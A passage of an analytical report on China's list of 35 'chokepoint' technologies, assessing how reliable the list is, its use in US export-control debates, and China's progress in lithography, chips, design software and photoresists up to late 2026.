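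Reverse engineering is harder to document because few people would advertise it. Su Jie, a steel researcher, said China was still at the "copying" stage in stainless steel for aerospace. Murphy suggests that the newspaper may have left the foreign suppliers out of the article to avoid revealing whom China was copying, which is reasonable but only a guess. Copying also has limits. Researchers who hoped to start a Chinese electron microscope company asked why the manufacturer FEI had no relevant patents to consult, and learned that many of its production methods were trade secrets.

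The articles describe mixed results from buying foreign companies. When the American company Illumina raised the price of reagents for its gene sequencers, a Chinese customer, almost certainly BGI, bought another foreign company and eventually built a Chinese sequencer. The medical equipment maker Neusoft bought a foreign manufacturer of CT scanners in 2017, but the newspaper was unsure whether the purchase would bring the core technology to China. The Chinese company Midea already owned the German robot maker KUKA, but the articles still listed KUKA among the foreign firms whose algorithms were far better than China's.

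### How reliable is the list?

The newspaper gave no rule for choosing the 35 technologies. The list omits computer-controlled machine tools, for instance, although Liang and Gao treat them as a typical chokepoint. The choice may partly reflect what particular reporters knew. Gao Bo wrote six of the eleven electronics articles, and Zhang Jiaxing wrote three of the four on biology and medicine. Academics have no agreed method either. According to the review *Research Progress on Connotation Characteristics and Identification Methods of Strangle Technology*, Chinese methods for identifying chokepoints are still immature and use too few kinds of data.

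The items also vary greatly in importance. "Microchips" covers a whole industry, while the iCLIP entry concerns supplies for a single laboratory method. Airworthiness standards are not a product. China had written its own in 2009, but it lacked the experience with engines that would persuade other countries to accept its certificates. The table of areas counts all 35 items equally, so it shows the range of the newspaper's concerns but not where a cut-off would do most harm.

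Many of the people quoted would gain from government help. Four of the five experts on photoresists worked for two Chinese photoresist makers, and the article recommended that the state support the industry. An executive at a piston pump company also asked for "policy support". Such people have reason to describe the gap as serious but fixable with public money. Not everyone quoted had the same interest, though. One of the two experts on database software worked for IBM, and emphasised how costly it was to switch from a foreign system.

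In the LiDAR row of Murphy's table, the column on China's difficulties mistakenly repeats a passage about robot force sensors from the touch sensor row, so the table omits what the newspaper reported about China's problems with LiDAR. Some of that information is in CSET's earlier translation, which states that Velodyne had over 80 percent of the market and that Chinese products had "almost no influence".

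### The ballpoint-pen objection

A more basic objection is that any list of single products leaves out the industry around them. The newsletter The Asymmetric illustrates this with the ballpoint pen. China depended on imports for the steel balls in pen tips, so in 2011 the science ministry launched a national research project on materials for pens. After five years and 60 million yuan in state funding, the state-owned steelmaker TISCO made pen tips in China, and its shares rose by nearly 30 percent.

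Chinese pen makers were reluctant to use the new balls, which did not work well with the Swiss machines in their factories or with Japanese and German ink. Steel mills had little reason to set up a production line for such a small quantity. Years later, China reportedly still imported 80 percent of its ballpoints. The industry expert Lin Xueping concludes from this that chokepoint products are only "the tip of the iceberg" and that listing them is far from enough.

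This objection applies strongly to the bare list of 35 names, but less to the articles behind it. The investor Luo Haoyuan told the newspaper that a company that bought or built a vacuum evaporator still had to perfect the rest of the production chain to make good OLED screens. The photoresist and fuel cell articles also called for improvements to whole production chains. Even Suzhou NanoMicro, with its new way of growing microspheres, had to buy foreign raw materials because the Chinese ones contained too many impurities.

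## The studies in the export-control debate, and the chip technologies since 2018

American writers on export controls have mostly used the list of 35 technologies as a public guide to where China is vulnerable. They have paid less attention to the articles' explanations of why Chinese companies kept buying abroad.

In 2022 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed all 35 technologies in a footnote, credited Murphy, and wrote that "Beijing judges" them to be choke points. This overstates the evidence, because a newspaper chose the items and government agencies kept their own lists. The commission used the list to show that Chinese worries extend beyond well-known fields such as quantum computing to small specialised parts, such as the radio-frequency components in phones. Its recommendations mostly concern American dependence on Chinese goods such as drug ingredients and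 rare earths, and none mentions the 35 technologies.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, relied on Murphy's study for a bigger claim. Its *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023) argues that the turning point for China's leaders was the ZTE order of April 2018, not the US restrictions of October 2022 on selling China advanced AI chips and the technology for making them. The paper's first piece of evidence is that the Chinese government "immediately began commissioning research" on China's weaknesses, and its example is the newspaper series. But Murphy's study does not show that the government commissioned the articles.

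CSIS's other evidence is better. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told national leaders that the ZTE ban showed the danger of relying on imported chips and software. The next year, the central government added $35 billion to a chip investment fund it had launched in 2014 with $21 billion.

Defense One's *China's chip chokepoints* (2024) takes the list from the newspaper without mentioning CSET. It counts eight items related to advanced chips, while CSIS counted seven. The difference probably comes from items such as ultra-precision polishing, which serve several industries. Defense One also suggests a chokepoint that the newspaper missed, the "scribe and break" machines that cut finished wafers into separate chips. In 2024 US authorities charged a buyer over a plan to send a Californian machine of this kind to a sanctioned company in Chengdu.

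These documents cite the CSET studies, but none shows that either study changed an export rule. The October 2022 controls came five months after Chokepoints, but CSIS points out that the Biden administration also had classified intelligence. The Dutch government had blocked exports of the most advanced lithography machines to China before Murphy's study existed. Chokepoints probably gave people who already favoured controls a convenient Chinese source to quote.

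The Wish List fits this debate less well. Daniels summarised it in the 2023 policy brief, but that brief was also a CSET publication. Most of the list's projects involve investments, joint ventures or licences, which are partly a matter for investment screening. Export controls and investment screening are connected, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American companies, uses a list of technologies to decide which deals companies must report. The commission warned that important deals might go unnoticed if that list was not detailed enough. Most of the 642 projects were outside the United States, so even a perfect American list would miss them.

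### Would a cut-off hurt China or help its suppliers?

The 35 technologies can be read as a list of where the United States and its allies could do the most damage by refusing to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee argued for this approach in a January 2024 report prepared under its chairman, Michael McCaul. The committee wrote that China's chip ambitions "may become prohibitively costly and time-intensive" if Washington and a handful of allies fully restricted the country's access to chip architectures, design software, machine tools and fabrication facilities. The passage uses the word "chokepoints" but cites no source for them.

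There is some evidence that denying China technology hurts it. The first rounds of chip controls raised prices for some devices in China and forced companies to cut jobs, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. But the controls need allies' cooperation, because the Netherlands and Japan dominate some of the most important items. Defense One notes that many of the countries that make chip equipment would prefer to keep some sales to China.

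The articles behind the list also support the opposite policy conclusion. When Chinese companies have been avoiding a domestic product, an export control removes the foreign alternative and gives the domestic supplier customers it could not win by itself. Even the fear of a ban can prompt some domestic research. Liu Bo, chief scientist at a Beijing rail maintenance company, told the newspaper that in 2016, two years before the ZTE order, the company had stepped up research on milling cutters "to ward off possible embargoes or unilateral price increases".

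CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes this happening in chips. Chinese customers had been slow to adopt the more advanced domestic chips and equipment, and CSIS attributes a major shift towards domestic sources to the controls. It notes that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of the shift, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova (2025) similarly conclude that current rules push China to build its own EDA software and so undermine American technology leadership.

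Much of the disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that China had identified lithography as a strategic technology well before the American restrictions. An unnamed US official told CSIS that even before October 2022, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". If so, the new controls gave China little extra reason to become self-reliant, and Washington might as well try to make the effort fail.

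This argument has two weaknesses. First, CSIS describes chip independence as a "nice to have" goal before the ZTE order and an urgent one afterwards, so an earlier American cut-off did create much of the motivation. Second, the official was talking about the intensity of China's efforts, and government effort does not make private companies buy domestic goods. Murphy's study shows how often they declined to. Controls may therefore have changed the behaviour of Chinese buyers even if they had little effect on the government's efforts.

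Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025) remark in *Semiconductors* that two chip professionals, asked whether the restrictions work, will probably give opposite answers. Both could be right about different products, because much depends on whether a usable Chinese alternative exists. Murphy's *Appendix* has examples of products with and without one. The Japanese company Canon Tokki made at most a dozen or so high-end vacuum evaporators a year, at over $100 million each, and the newspaper named no Chinese maker. Losing that supplier would have hurt screen makers and helped nobody in China for years. In diesel fuel injection, by contrast, several Chinese companies were already in mass production, and engine makers were buying their systems as a "supplement or backup". A foreign cut-off might have made those companies the main suppliers.

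### Two forecasts from 2018

Xia Gang, chief engineer at the China Information Security Research Institute, thought the effect of a ban on EDA software would depend on how long it lasted. He considered a short ban very worrying, because Chinese users would look for pirated copies and wait for it to end. He thought a ban lasting perhaps decades would force China to "stand on its own feet".

In 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted only the most advanced EDA software, which designers need for 3-nanometre chips. Two years later Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor) still held 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Defense One. That fits Xia's view that users stay with foreign software while they can get it. Reinsch and Junusova describe China building its own tools, which also fits the second half of the forecast, but Xia expected that effect to take decades, so it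 is too early to judge. The prediction about piracy is harder to check because companies do not disclose that they use stolen software.

Hu Weiwu, who was responsible for China's Loongson processors, made bolder predictions. Hu said China could have coped with the embargo on ZTE if it had come in 2023 instead of 2018, and expected China to have a chip ecosystem competitive with Intel-Microsoft and Arm-Android as early as 2025.

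Huawei's experience partly tests the first prediction. American controls had effectively cut the company off from 5G technology, but in 2023, the year Hu named, it returned to the 5G phone market with the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the phone's main chip and the Chinese company SMIC made it, according to CSIS. However, SMIC is believed to have used an ASML machine acquired before the controls, so the success depended on earlier imports. A phone chip is also weak evidence about the optical-network chips that ZTE had lost. Hu was perhaps half right, because a large Chinese company could survive heavy restrictions by 2023, but the industry still needed foreign equipment.

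The prediction for 2025 was too optimistic. Loongson presented a 64-core server that year, which Li's *Made in China, built to compete* described as a challenge to Intel. But an ecosystem also needs software, developers and many customers, and one server is little evidence of those. The United States had put Loongson on a trade blacklist, and the company was still evaluating 7-nanometre manufacturing for its future chips, according to Pan's *Tech war*. Hu founded Loongson, which may help explain the optimism.

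### Lithography in late 2026

Most lithography machines in use work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines are more advanced and use light of a much shorter wavelength. The Made in China 2025 roadmap called for domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV equipment before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

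In July 2025 CSET published *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive*, which found that Chinese companies had gained market share in several kinds of chipmaking equipment. But Fang (2025) reported in *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* that China had made little progress in lithography over the previous five years. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen wrote that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint".

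A year later China started producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. That was about a year and a half after the roadmap's deadline. It is real progress from 2018, when the best Chinese machine the newspaper described reached 90 nanometres, but output is small. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put it at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML.

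In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) said that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90 percent of the key components in its newest machines for printing circuits on wafers. The machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If the figure is right, foreign governments would find it harder to stop SMEE by cutting off parts. But the figure doesn't measure the machines' precision or reliability, and the remaining components could include those that are hardest to replace.

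EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source, also with a claimed 90 percent of domestic components. Its output was 15 watts, and it was three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Mass production would therefore begin in late 2029 at the earliest, just inside the roadmap's deadline, and the light source is only one part of a lithography machine. James reported that a separate Chinese EUV prototype had produced no chips by August.

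Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, thought the publicity might be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. The incentives have therefore changed since 2018, when the newspaper's editor wanted to discourage boasting. Chinese claims of progress now deserve at least as much caution as the earlier claims of weakness.

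Foreign rules still allowed some imports at the end of 2025. That December, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) reported that a House committee wanted to ban all sales of immersion DUV machines to China. CNAS also wanted Germany, which dominates optical systems, to coordinate controls with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. *Science and Technology Daily* had pointed to the same weakness in its first article, on ASML's German lenses. A complete ban would give Chinese lithography makers a protected market just as they have machines to sell. But at five machines a year, they could not replace the lost imports for a long time.

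### Chips, design software and photoresists

By the newspaper's standard, China has solved part of its chip problem. It could not make 10-nanometre chips in 2018, but SMIC has since made 7-nanometre ones. Foreign companies also advanced, and by 2024 the leading edge was 2 to 3 nanometres.

The Chinese chips are also expensive to make. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, gets a yield of about 20 percent on its best processors, according to the Taipei Times (2026), so each working chip costs about as much as manufacturing five. At a yield of 80 percent, it would cost as much as manufacturing 1.25. Karl Li, an investment manager at Aberdeen Investments, described a "considerable supply deficit" in advanced manufacturing capacity. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* includes an estimate that China will not make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until late 2027, about five years after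 Nvidia did.

Chinese EDA software has changed less. In 2024, much as in 2018, it could handle analog circuits and simpler chips but did not seem able to compete at the high end. China will probably replace foreign programs for some types of chip well before any Chinese company can cover the whole design process.

The situation for photoresists was similar in October 2024. Chinese companies made the less advanced kinds, which sold well worldwide for use in cheap chips, and were investing in better ones. Japanese companies dominated the kind used with EUV light, and even South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers depended on them, Defense One reported.

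### What counts as solved?

By one Chinese count, 60 to 70 percent of the 35 problems are solved, or roughly 21 to 24 items. Zhang gives this figure in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*, a translation published by the newsletter Baiguan in May 2025. The solved items include heavy-duty gas turbines, landing-gear steel and LiDAR.

A tally like this gives lithography the same weight as milling cutters, so it could easily be accurate while the most important dependencies remain. The tally also depends on what "solved" means. The easiest test is whether China has a prototype, a harder one is whether it can mass-produce the product, and the hardest is whether Chinese companies choose the domestic product when they could buy a foreign one.

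The *Appendix* shows how much the results of these tests can differ. Chinese companies already made high-pressure piston pumps in 2018, so by the first test China had solved the problem before the newspaper wrote about it. But the Chinese pumps ran for less than 2,000 hours on average without failing, compared with over 8,000 for foreign ones. China imported more than 90 percent of the pumps in the highest pressure range, and most of its tanks and other armoured vehicles used foreign pumps.

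The three items in Zhang's tally also started from different positions. Baosteel had introduced its own version of the main American landing-gear steel by 2018, and the newspaper expected this steel to replace imports in later models of China's C919 airliner. In LiDAR, Huang Wuling, a Chinese specialist in intelligent vehicles, thought that a switch to sensors without rotating parts would let Chinese companies "stand on the same starting line" as foreign ones. Gas turbines were harder, because China relied on foreign companies for maintenance and spare parts as well as for the core manufacturing technology, and building one large Chinese turbine would not end that dependence.

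Trust is hard to measure while export controls are in force, because a Chinese company that buys a domestic chip may think it is good enough or may be unable to get a better one. Products that foreign suppliers can still sell freely would provide better evidence. The ballpoint pens that The Asymmetric describes were one such case, and Chinese factories mostly kept buying the imported balls.

A solution can also be temporary. China was at the forefront of research on transmission electron microscopes in the 1960s and 1970s, and in 1979 it put a Chinese-made one on a postage stamp. By 2018, according to one of the newspaper's experts, no company in China made them.
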